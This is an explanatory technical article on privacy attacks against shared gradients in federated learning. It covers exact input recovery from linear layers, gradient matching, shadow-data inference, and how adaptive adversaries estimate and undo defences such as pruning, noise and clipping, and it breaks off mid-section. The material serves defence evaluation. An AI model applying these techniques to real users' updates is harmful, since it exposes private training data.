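# Static and adaptive adversaries in privacy attacks on gradients

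## What a gradient reveals and how defences alter it

In a privacy attack on gradients, an attacker uses the gradients from a model's training to learn about the private training data. A gradient, computed at every training step, is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter, giving the rate at which the model's error changes as that parameter changes. The gradient depends on the data, so anyone who obtains it gets some information about the data. People who share gradients therefore often alter them first, for instance by adding noise or deleting entries, and an attacker may or may not know which alteration they chose.

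### Federated learning and the server's view

Data owners share gradients mostly in federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* with mobile phones in mind. A central server holds the model, and the phones, or clients, hold the data. In each round, the server sends the current parameters to a random selection of clients. Each client computes an update on its own data and returns only that update. The server then averages the updates and applies the result to the model. In the simplest version, FedSGD, the update is the gradient itself. In the more common FedAvg, each client takes several training steps before it replies, so the server receives the accumulated effect of several gradients.

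For a batch of $B$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, the gradient is

$$g = \nabla_\theta \, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$ and $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is.

Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that Google and Apple have both used federated learning for phone keyboards, and that hospitals and banks have used it to train on records they cannot pool. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilots to Production*, describe three US nuclear-security laboratories that train language models on proprietary data this way, sharing only model weights between sites.

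McMahan and colleagues base the privacy case for federated learning on the point that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. They give an exception in a footnote. If a model's inputs record only which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient identify exactly which words the user typed.

The standard attacker is an honest-but-curious server. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a server that may store and analyse every client's update, but may not change the model's architecture or send out doctored parameters to make the attack easier. The server doesn't need to break in, because clients already send it their updates. An eavesdropper on the connection would be in much the same position.

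Some systems limit what the server sees. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, shows the server only the sum of many clients' updates. Google's newer system reveals even less. Daly and colleagues explain that devices now upload encrypted training data to trusted hardware, which trains the model, and that the operator receives only the results. The attacks below therefore apply to designs in which someone other than the client still handles gradients.

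### An exact leak in a linear layer

For one common kind of layer, recovering the input takes a single division. In a fully connected layer every unit receives every input value. Unit $j$ multiplies the input $x$ by its weights $w_j$ and adds a bias $b_j$:

$$z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j.$$

The loss depends on this unit's weights and bias only through $z_j$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}\, x = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j}\, x.$$

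The weight gradient is the input multiplied by the bias gradient, and the update contains both gradients. Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) and the bias gradient is −0.4. The weight gradient is then (−0.08, −0.32, −0.20). The server divides each entry by −0.4 and recovers the input exactly. It needs neither the label nor knowledge of later layers. This works whenever the bias gradient is not zero.

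*SSGD* (2020) credits the single-unit derivation to Phong and colleagues. Geiping and colleagues proved that the same step works for a fully connected layer anywhere in a network. In image classifiers, such layers usually come after convolutional layers, so the division yields the network's internal features rather than the pixels.

With a batch, the division gives a mixture of the inputs. If a second input, (0.6, 0.4, 0.1), has a bias gradient of −0.1 at the same unit, the contributions sum to a weight gradient of (−0.14, −0.36, −0.21) and a bias gradient of −0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives (0.28, 0.72, 0.42), which is four parts of the first input to one part of the second. Bouros and Liavas (2026) make the general point in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that, with the right scaling, the batch gradient is an affine combination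 of the inputs, a weighted sum whose weights add up to one.

Batching protects inputs less than this suggests, because many networks follow the layer with a ReLU, which outputs zero whenever $z_j$ is negative. An input that leaves a unit inactive adds nothing to that unit's gradient, so if just one input in the batch activates the unit, division recovers that input exactly. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) apply this repeatedly in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*. Their attacker recovers an input that is alone in activating a unit, works out its label, computes that example's contribution to the gradient and subtracts it. This leaves other inputs alone in activating a unit, and the attacker can then recover those too. From one round of FedSGD, an honest-but-curious server recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128.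 The networks had a fully connected first layer, which most image models lack.

### Gradient matching and trained predictors

Most networks offer no such shortcut, and attackers fall back on two more general methods. The first is gradient matching, which Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced. The attacker starts with a dummy input $x'$ made of random noise and a random dummy label $y'$, and computes the gradient they would produce. An optimiser then adjusts the dummy, leaving the model's parameters alone, until its gradient fits the observed one:

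$$\min_{x',\,y'} \;\lVert \nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x'), y') - g \rVert_2^2.$$

When the dummy's gradient matches the real one, the dummy usually resembles the private example. Zhu and colleagues recovered small images almost pixel for pixel and sentences nearly word for word. But the setup of their image experiments made the attack easier. The networks were untrained, and the researchers had replaced the ReLUs with smoother functions because the optimiser needs second derivatives.

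Later attacks needed fewer of these favourable conditions. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the attacker can read the label directly from the gradient and then search only for the input. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative at the network's final outputs is negative for the correct class and positive for every other. Geiping and colleagues replaced the squared distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths, and added a penalty that favours smooth images. Their attack worked on trained networks of realistic depth and could recover several images from the averaged gradient of 100.

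Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, derived an error bound for gradient matching that grows with the square root of batch size and of image resolution. The proof assumes convexity, which deep networks do not generally have, but reconstructions also got worse in their experiments as batch size and resolution increased. They judged gradient matching the most practical kind of reconstruction because it needs no extra data and no malicious server, but found its results unsatisfactory.

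The second method trains a predictor using shadow data, which are examples the attacker holds that resemble the private ones. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The attacker draws batches from the shadow data for which the sensitive fact is known, such as batches of women's records and batches of men's. The attacker then computes each batch's gradient with the current model, which a server already has, trains a classifier to predict the fact from the gradient, and applies that classifier to the client's gradient. A random forest of 50 decision trees and 1,000 shadow records were enough for most of the paper's attacks. A server that observes several rounds can add up the evidence from each.

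A predictor can also output the whole input. In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network to map gradients to images. They used the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, as shadow data and its separate test images as the private data. Each training run took about an hour and a half on a consumer graphics card. Gradient matching starts a new search for every gradient, while a predictor is trained in advance and its accuracy depends on how well the shadow data resembles the target data.

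### What the attacker wants to know

An attacker may try to reconstruct the training input itself, which is also called gradient inversion, or to infer one fact about it. Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of inference attack. Their census data can illustrate these, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

- **Attribute inference** recovers a feature that the model takes as input, such as gender when gender is a column in the table.
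- **Property inference** recovers something the owner left out of the inputs but which correlates with them: gender again, after someone has deleted the column.
- **Distributional inference** estimates what share of the batch has a property, for instance whether between 20% and 40% of the records belong to women.
- **User inference** picks out whose data produced the gradient from a list of candidates.

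An attacker can use gradients to infer facts that have nothing to do with the model's task. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) inferred from a gender classifier's updates whether the people in the training photos wore glasses. They attributed this to deep networks forming internal representations of many features, whether or not those features are useful.

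Matching gets harder as more images are mixed in one gradient, but Li and colleagues found that all four inference attacks got stronger with larger batches. In the attribute, property and user attacks, every record in a batch shared the sensitive value, so averaging cancelled the differences between records and left the common signal. This setup fits a client whose data all comes from one person. A client with a mixed batch would presumably leak less about any single attribute.

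### The basic defences

A defence mechanism $M$ is a function the client applies to its gradient before sending it. The server receives the released gradient $\tilde g = M(g)$. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* that the mechanism should hide sensitive information yet leave enough for the server to train on.

The table shows five mechanisms applied to the example unit above. The unit's gradient, with the bias gradient as the fourth entry, is (−0.08, −0.32, −0.20, −0.40), and its length (the square root of the sum of squares) is about 0.56.

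| Defence | Formula | Released gradient in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | $\tilde g = g + \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$ | (−0.03, −0.43, −0.18, −0.32), one possible draw with $\sigma = 0.1$ |
| Clipping | $\tilde g = g \cdot \min(1, C/\lVert g\rVert_2)$ | (−0.036, −0.144, −0.090, −0.180) with $C = 0.25$ |
| Pruning | $\tilde g_k = g_k$ if $\lvert g_k\rvert \ge \tau$, otherwise 0 | (0, −0.32, 0, −0.40) with half the entries pruned |
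| Sign compression | $\tilde g_k = \operatorname{sign}(g_k)$ | (−1, −1, −1, −1) |
| DP-SGD | $\tilde g = \frac1B\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$ | (0.014, −0.254, −0.070, −0.100) with $B = 1$, $C = 0.25$, $\sigma = 0.4$ and the same draw |

Here $\mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$ is Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each entry with standard deviation $\sigma$. The bound $C$ caps the gradient's length. The pruning rate is the share of entries set to zero, and it determines the threshold $\tau$. A rate of 99% keeps only the largest 1% of entries. Pruning and sign compression are appealing as defences partly because they also save bandwidth.

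DP-SGD combines clipping with noise. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), the client clips each example's gradient $g_i$ to get $\bar g_i$, then sums the clipped gradients and adds noise once. Clipping each gradient separately limits how much any one record can change the sum, and the noise is scaled to that limit. This gives the method a formal privacy guarantee. The same $\sigma$ can mean quite different amounts of noise in different papers. Abadi and colleagues state it as a multiple of the clipping limit $C$, whereas Li and colleagues state it as the standard deviation itself and add noise to each example's gradient separately.

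### Measuring the leak

Reconstructions call for a measure of likeness. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared difference between the original and the recovered pixels, so a lower value means more leakage. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}\right),$$

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value. Higher means more leakage. With pixels between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.1 is 10 decibels and an MSE of 0.01 is 20.

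Both measures treat pixels as independent, and Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024) warn in *Dealing Doubt* that they can miss leaks a person would notice. For example, Geiping and colleagues found that their reconstructions from a trained network looked better than those from an untrained one but had a lower PSNR. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by the features that a pretrained vision network computes from them. Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so a lower value means more leakage.

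For inference attacks, higher means more leakage in every metric used here. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the attacker gives a higher score to a random batch with the property than to a random batch without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Advantage corrects for facts that are easy to guess anyway:

$$\text{Adv} = \frac{\max(p - p^*, 0)}{1 - p^*},$$

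where $p$ is the attacker's success rate and $p^*$ is the success rate of someone who never sees the gradient and always names the most common value. If 60% of batches have that value and the attacker is right 90% of the time, the advantage is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. An attacker who does worse than the blind guess scores 0.

The true positive rate at 1% false positives measures how much an attacker can establish with confidence. The attacker sets a threshold so strict that only 1% of the batches without the property pass it, and the metric is the share of batches with the property that still pass. This rate can differ sharply from average performance, as measured by AUROC. When Li and colleagues inferred gender from undefended gradients on a set of medical records, over several rounds, the AUROC was 0.81 but the true positive rate was only 0.16. They suspect the cause is the 18.9% of records that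 list gender as unknown, a category unrelated to anything else in the data.

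## The two adversaries defined

An adaptive adversary knows the defence mechanism $M$, and a static adversary does not. Li and colleagues formalise this distinction with a game, a method that privacy researchers adopted from cryptography. A challenger, acting as the data owner, holds a secret, and an adversary guesses it after receiving some information. The adversary's success rate over many plays measures how much of the secret that information reveals.

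### The inference game

One play goes as follows.

1. The challenger initialises the model and draws a training set from the population.
2. The challenger draws the sensitive variable $a$, for instance a gender.
3. The challenger draws a batch of records that fit $a$, such as 16 records of women.
4. The challenger computes the gradient $g$ of the loss on this batch, using the model's current parameters.
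5. The challenger applies the defence and obtains the released gradient $\tilde g = M(g)$. If there is no defence, $M$ returns $g$ unchanged.
6. The challenger trains the model for one epoch (one pass through the training set) and goes back to step 4 with the same batch, until the agreed number of rounds is over.
7. The adversary receives its information and names a value $\hat a$. It wins if $\hat a = a$.

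The game simplifies federated learning. The challenger trains the model in one place on the whole training set, and computes the batch gradient only to show it to the adversary. Because the challenger draws the secret and the batch at random, the success rate measures an average risk. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) warn in *SoK*, a survey of such games, that the risk for unusual records can be much higher than the average, and that measuring it requires a game in which the adversary picks the records.

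The two adversaries enter only at step 7.

| What the adversary receives | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| The loss function | yes | yes |
| The training algorithm | yes | yes |
| The joint distribution of the data and the sensitive variable (in practice, shadow data) | yes | yes |
| The model's parameters in each observed round | yes | yes |
| The released gradient in each observed round | yes | yes |
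| The defence mechanism $M$ | no | yes |
| The random numbers that $M$ drew | no | no |

In the game that Salem and colleagues use as their running example, the adversary receives the whole training algorithm and guesses whether a record was in the training set. If that algorithm is DP-SGD, it includes the clipping and the noise. The usual adversary in that literature is therefore already adaptive, and Li and colleagues had to separate $M$ from the training algorithm to define an adversary who lacks it.

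The simplest adaptive attack changes one step of the shadow-data method. Both attackers compute the gradient $g_a$ of each shadow batch, for which they know $a$. They then train their predictors on different pairs:

$$\text{static: } (g_a,\, a) \qquad\qquad \text{adaptive: } (M(g_a),\, a).$$

Both attackers apply their trained predictors to $\tilde g$. Under sign compression, the static attacker trains on values like −0.08 and −0.32, then applies the predictor to a list of ones and minus ones. The adaptive attacker trains only on ones and minus ones. Both use the same shadow data and type of predictor. If $M$ is random, the adaptive attacker makes its own fresh draws for the shadow gradients.

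Gradient matching has an equivalent. The attacker passes the dummy's gradient through the defence before comparing it with the released one:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \;\lVert M(\nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x'), y')) - \tilde g \rVert_2^2.$$

The definition of an adaptive adversary specifies what the adversary knows, but not how well it uses that knowledge. *United We Defend* (2026), a paper on guessing whether a record was in the training data, describes adaptive adversaries as knowing the defence completely and being free to change their attack in response. The adaptive attack in its experiments targets the aggregated model instead of the original target. This attack did noticeably worse than the ordinary one even with no defence in place, so an attack can meet the definition of adaptive and still be a weak test.

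### Type, parameters and random draws

"Knowing the defence" can mean three things. An attacker may know the defence's type, for example that clients add Gaussian noise. It may also know the parameters, such as the noise scale $\sigma$, the clipping bound $C$ or the pruning rate. Finally, it might know the random draws, which are the numbers that one client added to one gradient. The adaptive adversary knows the type and the parameters but never receives the draws.

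A defence's parameters include how long it runs. Luo, Yau and Song (2025), in *SVDefense*, attacked a defence called CENSOR, which its designers switch on only for the first few epochs of training because it would otherwise ruin the model. An attacker who knows the number of protected epochs can wait until they are over before attacking.

A parameter can even be a whole trained network. One of the defences that Li and colleagues tested, adversarial perturbation, nudges the gradient so as to fool a classifier that the client has trained. An attacker may know this recipe without having the client's classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, met the same situation in a neighbouring field. They studied detectors for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err, and they distinguished three attackers:

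- A zero-knowledge adversary is unaware that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge adversary knows the kind of detector and how the defender trained it, but has no access to the detector itself.
- A perfect-knowledge adversary has the detector and its parameters.

The static adversary corresponds to Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker, and the adaptive adversary to their perfect-knowledge attacker. Their limited-knowledge attacker trains a substitute detector on similar data and attacks the substitute. An attacker facing adversarial perturbation could do much the same. This would be easier in Li and colleagues' experiments, where the attacker and the client have the same public data.

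The random draws are off limits because an attacker who had them could undo any defence that relies on noise. Take the unit from the earlier example, with gradient (−0.08, −0.32, −0.20, −0.40), where the last entry is the bias gradient. The client drew the noise (0.05, −0.11, 0.02, 0.08) and released the sum, (−0.03, −0.43, −0.18, −0.32). An attacker who knows only that $\sigma = 0.1$ can still divide the first three entries by the last, but gets (0.09, 1.34, 0.56) where the true input is (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). An attacker who knows the draw subtracts it,

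$$\tilde g - n = (g + n) - n = g,$$

and then divides to recover the input exactly. More noise would not help, since the subtraction works just as well with a $\sigma$ of 1,000.

DP-SGD does no better in the example. Subtracting the noise leaves the clipped gradient (−0.036, −0.144, −0.090, −0.180), and dividing by its last entry gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) again, because clipping one example's gradient scales every entry by the same factor. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the *probabilities* of the possible outputs. Once the noise draws are fixed, each dataset gives only one output, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. Pruning and sign compression use no random draws, so an adaptive adversary facing either one knows everything about $M$.

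Other researchers make the same distinction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), on defences against adversarial examples, treats the random values and their distribution as separate things that a defender might reveal or keep secret. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) gives the attacker full access to the defence except for the state of its random number generator. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider such a secret fair if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness from a known distribution qualifies, but a single random vector that the defender adds every time does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the observed output with the expected one. A client that reused one noise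 vector in every round would have this problem, because the server could cancel the noise by subtracting one released gradient from the next.

An attacker who never receives the random draws can sometimes still estimate them. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) attacks models that use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. The attacker knows the dropout rate and which layers use it, since both are part of the model's architecture, but not which units were off. The attacker starts with a random guess at the pattern and adjusts it together with the dummy text until the resulting gradient matches the real one. Luo and colleagues used a similar method against PRECODE, a defence that inserts a random layer before the model's output.

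This works when a modest number of random values affects many gradient entries at once, but not when each entry has independent noise. Each entry then adds its own unknown, so any dummy input fits the released gradient perfectly with some choice of noise. The attacker can at most prefer dummy inputs for which the required noise would be a plausible draw.

### Other meanings of "adaptive" and other kinds of strength

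The terms "static" and "adaptive" have a different meaning in cryptography, where they describe when an adversary chooses which participants in a multiparty protocol to corrupt. A static adversary chooses before the protocol starts, while an adaptive adversary chooses as it runs, based on what it has seen. Both know the full protocol, so both would count as adaptive by the standard of the inference game.

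In differential privacy, "adaptive" also refers to the order of events. An analyst's queries are adaptive if each one depends on the answers to earlier ones, and adaptive composition theorems bound the total privacy loss over such a sequence. The privacy analysis of DP-SGD uses these theorems even when nobody is attacking, because each gradient depends on parameters that earlier noisy gradients helped to set. In the inference game, both adversaries observe without making queries.

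An adaptive adversary only watches, which also separates it from a malicious server. Shi and colleagues survey servers that send different models to different clients or plant components in the model that make data easier to recover from gradients. In one design, the server adds a layer whose units respond to images above successive levels of brightness. If only one image in the batch falls between two neighbouring levels, subtracting one unit's gradient from the next isolates that image's contribution, and a division then recovers the image. Such attacks can work on very large batches and get around secure aggregation, but they leave evidence with the client. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a detector that checks the model's parameters for suspicious changes before local training begins. This detector would not catch an honest-but-curious server that knows the defence, because that server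 sends out the correct model and does its extra work in private.

An informed adversary knows every record except the one under attack. Researchers use informed adversaries to prove limits on reconstruction. Salem and colleagues describe the closely related adversary of differential privacy, who picks two datasets that differ in one record and guesses which of them the learner used. An attacker could know the other records, $M$, both or neither.

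An adaptive adversary is most easily confused with one who has more shadow data. Li and colleagues vary the amount of shadow data separately, along with the number of rounds the adversary observes. When they deleted the gender column from census data and inferred gender from the gradients, 100 shadow records were enough for an AUROC of 0.92 with no defence. But with only 100 shadow records, an adversary who observed ten rounds did no better than one who observed five. They suspect that gradients near the end of training are so small and alike that a predictor needs more data to tell them apart, and that the errors from each round add up.

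This confusion affects how people interpret results. Luo and colleagues object that an earlier adaptive attack, the gradient-to-image network of Wu and colleagues, assumes access to the private data's distribution. That is a fair criticism of the attack's realism, but it is unrelated to knowledge of the defence. A comparison of static and adaptive attacks isolates the effect of knowing $M$ only if both attackers have the same shadow data, as they do in the inference game.

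### An attacker who works out the defence

The definition is harder to apply when the attacker isn't told about the defence but can infer it from the released gradient. *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack for this case. The adversary may or may not know which defence the client uses, and if not, estimates the defence's parameters from the gradient.

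Pruning is the easiest to spot because it leaves zeros. Li, Zhang and colleagues use the share of non-zero entries to estimate how much the client kept. In the earlier example the client released (0, −0.32, 0, −0.40), which suggests a pruning rate of one half. A network with ReLUs produces some zeros without any defence, but an attacker can compute a few gradients on shadow data to see how many zeros are normal. The attacker can also tell from the zeros which entries the client removed. Feng and colleagues delete the same entries from the dummy's gradient and match only the rest. Soteria, a defence that removes gradient entries in a single layer, can be detected in the same way.

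Sign compression is at least as easy to recognize, because no ordinary gradient consists entirely of ones and minus ones. The adversary has no further parameter to estimate.

For clipping, Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate the bound in each layer as the length of the released gradient. In the example, the clipped gradient has a length of 0.25, which equals $C$. If the original gradient was already shorter than the bound, the estimate is too low. This does little harm to gradient matching, because the attacker shortens the dummy's gradient to the observed length, and a dummy identical to the private input already has a gradient of that length. The estimate is worse for DP-SGD, because the average of several separately clipped gradients is usually shorter than the bound, while the noise makes it longer again.

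Noise leaves no pattern in any single entry. Feng and colleagues propose looking at the total length. The attacker runs a dummy sample through the model, computes its gradient and compares its length with that of the client's gradient. If the two differ by more than some threshold, the attacker concludes that the client has added noise and rescales the dummy's gradient to suit. The reasoning depends on the number of parameters. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on $d$ entries changes the expected squared length to

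$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g + n \rVert_2^2 = \lVert g \rVert_2^2 + d\sigma^2.$$

In the four-entry example, the noise changes the gradient's length too little to notice, from 0.56 to 0.57. But the BERT language model that Feng and colleagues attacked most often has 110 million parameters. At that size, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 has a length of about 10, ten times that of a gradient clipped to length 1. When the noise is this much larger than the gradient, dividing the length of the released gradient by $\sqrt d$ gives a good estimate of $\sigma$.

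An adversary can also check the entries that should be zero. In McMahan and colleagues' example of a model that records which words occur in a text, these are the entries for words the user never typed. If all of them are slightly off zero, someone has added noise, and the spread of their values is a direct estimate of $\sigma$.

An attacker who estimates $M$ from the released gradients is static under the rules of the game, because the challenger never handed over $M$. But the attacker then runs the adaptive attack and, if its estimates are right, does so as well as someone who knew the defence from the start. Li, Zhang and colleagues call the attack adaptive in both cases, which seems sensible because the outcome depends on whether the attack takes $M$ into account. The static adversary in the experiments is therefore more limited than the rules require. The rules allow it to draw any conclusion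 from the released gradients, but in practice it trains on clean gradients or matches them and never considers that a defence might be present.

Real attackers who fit the description of a static adversary are hard to find when the defence is pruning or sign compression. With sign compression, for example, the attacker would have to feed a list of ones and minus ones into an attack designed for ordinary gradients without questioning the input. Someone running a published tool with its default settings on intercepted updates might do this. A server has less reason to overlook the defence and, as Luo and colleagues note, may have legitimate access to it anyway.

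The description fits a common test procedure much better, in which a researcher proposes a defence, runs existing attacks against it unchanged and reports that they fail. Carlini and Wagner used a zero-knowledge attack as a first step, reasoning that any defence should pass such an easy test and that a defence that fails it needs no further testing. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues wrote that there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

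The static adversary is a more plausible assumption when the defence leaves no visible trace in the gradient. By default, the adversarial perturbation that Li and colleagues tested changes each gradient entry by at most 0.005. The perturbed gradient has no telltale zeros or uniform values, so an attacker who had never heard of the method would have little reason to suspect it.

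## Why ignorance of the defence lowers the score but not the leak

Suppose the sensitive variable $a$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the gradient is a single number very close to $a$. A static attacker computes gradients on shadow data and finds one cluster near +1 and another near −1. The attacker therefore guesses +1 if the released gradient is positive and −1 if it is negative, which is always right when there is no defence.

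If the client flips the sign, so that $M(g) = -g$, the static attacker's rule is wrong every time, which gives an advantage of zero. The adaptive attacker trains on flipped gradients, learns the opposite rule and is right every time.

If $M$ adds Gaussian noise instead, the two clusters spread out but stay centred on +1 and −1. Zero is still the best threshold, so both attackers use the same rule and succeed equally often. If $M$ always outputs 0, both attackers can only guess.

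| Defence | Static attacker: success (advantage) | Adaptive attacker: success (advantage) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (1) | 100% (1) |
| Sign flip | 0% (0) | 100% (1) |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 1$ | 84% (0.68) | 84% (0.68) |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 2$ | 69% (0.38) | 69% (0.38) |
| Constant output | 50% (0) | 50% (0) |

The static attacker's advantage is zero for both the sign flip and the constant output, although the sign flip reveals $a$ completely and the constant output reveals nothing about it.

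The tie under Gaussian noise depends on the two values being equally common. Suppose 80% of batches have $a = +1$ and $\sigma = 2$. The static rule is still right 69% of the time, but always guessing +1 would be right 80% of the time. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ moves the threshold down to −2.77, guesses −1 only on strong evidence, and is right 81% of the time. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2022) reports a similar effect with real data, in attacks that inferred which of three gene types a patient had from a drug-dosing model with Gaussian noise on its parameters. As the noise grew, an attack that picked the closest match became less accurate than the blind guess, while a version that used $\sigma$ to balance closeness of match against how common each gene type was stayed at or above that baseline.

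### The Bayes-optimal adversary

Balunović and colleagues derived the best possible attack for reconstruction. They count a reconstruction $f(\tilde g)$ as a success if it lies within a distance $\delta$ of the private input $x$. The attacker's risk is the probability of failure:

$$R(f) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde g} \int_{B(f(\tilde g),\,\delta)} p(x \mid \tilde g)\, dx,$$

where $B(f(\tilde g), \delta)$ is the ball of radius $\delta$ around the reconstruction. To minimise the risk, the attacker has to choose, for each released gradient, the ball that is most likely to contain the private input. As $\delta$ shrinks, this becomes the single most probable input. By Bayes' rule, $p(x \mid \tilde g)$ is proportional to $p(\tilde g \mid x)\,p(x)$, so the Bayes-optimal adversary outputs

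$$f^*(\tilde g) = \arg\max_x \;\big[\log p(\tilde g \mid x) + \log p(x)\big].$$

The second term, the prior, measures how plausible an input is before the attacker sees the gradient. A photograph of a dog scores higher than random pixels. The first term is the probability that a client holding $x$ would release $\tilde g$. To calculate it, the attacker needs the model, which turns $x$ into a gradient, and $M$, which turns that gradient into the released one. Both adversaries have the model and some knowledge of $p(x)$, but only the adaptive adversary knows $M$ and can therefore calculate the first term.

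An attacker can only approximate this optimum in practice. Nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of photographs, so Balunović and colleagues used the same preference for smooth images as Geiping and colleagues. They estimated the integral over the ball from randomly sampled points and searched for the maximum with an ordinary optimiser, which may stop at a poor solution.

### Optimal attacks on the wrong defence

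Existing gradient-matching attacks turn out to maximise the same expression, each with its own assumption about $M$. If $M$ adds Gaussian noise, then

$$\log p(\tilde g \mid x) = C - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert \tilde g - \nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x), y) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $C$ is a constant. Maximising this means minimising the squared distance between the two gradients, which is what Zhu and colleagues' original attack does. If all inputs are equally plausible, the attacker doesn't even need to know $\sigma$. With any other prior, $\sigma$ determines how much weight the prior gets, as in the example with 80% of batches at +1.

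Other distances correspond to other distributions. For Laplacian noise, which produces large deviations more often than Gaussian noise does, the right measure is the sum of absolute differences. Cosine similarity corresponds to

$$\log p(\tilde g \mid x) = C + \kappa\,\cos\!\big(\tilde g,\, \nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big), \qquad \kappa > 0.$$

Balunović and colleagues print a minus sign here, which would favour gradients pointing in opposite directions. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it gives a proper probability distribution only if the gradient's length has a limit, which clipping provides. Cosine matching therefore suits clipped gradients even when the attacker doesn't know about the clipping. In the running example, the clipped gradient (−0.036, −0.144, −0.090, −0.180) points in the same direction as the original, so the true input gets a perfect score. Squared error would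 count the shorter length as a mismatch.

With no defence, the true input fits perfectly under any of these measures, but a defence can change which input fits best. In the same example, where the true input is (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), pruning half the gradient's entries gives (0, −0.32, 0, −0.40). An attacker who minimises squared error will prefer (0, 0.8, 0), because it reproduces the released gradient exactly, while the true input leaves an error of 0.046. Running the optimiser for longer only brings the attacker closer to the wrong answer. An attacker who knows about the pruning knows only that the first and third entries were smaller than the others. Both inputs then fit equally well, and the attacker can use the prior and the gradients of other units to choose between them. Pruning the dummy's gradient too, as Luo and colleagues do, also makes both inputs fit equally well.

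Communications engineers have long studied this situation as mismatched decoding. Scarlett, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding*, describe a receiver that has an incorrect model of a noisy channel and treats it as correct. *Mismatch Capacity under Stochastic Decoding* (2026) points out that most coding theorems assume the receiver knows the channel. For any code, the receiver makes the fewest errors by using the channel's true probabilities. Choosing the nearest message is the best rule for Gaussian noise, but it can be a poor one for other noise. The mismatch capacity is the rate at which messages can get through to a receiver with a fixed, possibly wrong rule, and it can be well below the capacity of the channel itself. A static attack measures something like the mismatch capacity, while a privacy claim concerns what the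 channel can carry.

The analogy is imperfect, because a sender chooses a code to help the receiver and a client doesn't want to help an attacker. But it extends to attackers who work out the defence for themselves. Scarlett and colleagues note that some decoding rules reach full capacity on a wide class of channels even when the receiver doesn't know which channel is in use, although nobody had found an efficient way to run them.

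### Testing the theory on images

Balunović and colleagues compared three attacks on the same released gradients. One used the correct $p(\tilde g \mid x)$ for each defence, and the other two used squared error and cosine similarity. They attacked single images on a small convolutional network, before training and after 500 steps, and averaged the results over 100 images. The attacks are very sensitive to their settings, so the researchers tried about 500 combinations of settings for each. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain large differences.

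The defences were Gaussian or Laplacian noise with a scale of 0.1, either alone or after setting a random half of the gradient entries to zero. For pruning followed by Gaussian noise, the correct probability of each released entry is

$$p(\tilde g_k \mid x) = \tfrac12\,\mathcal N(\tilde g_k;\, 0,\, \sigma^2) + \tfrac12\,\mathcal N(\tilde g_k;\, g_k(x),\, \sigma^2),$$

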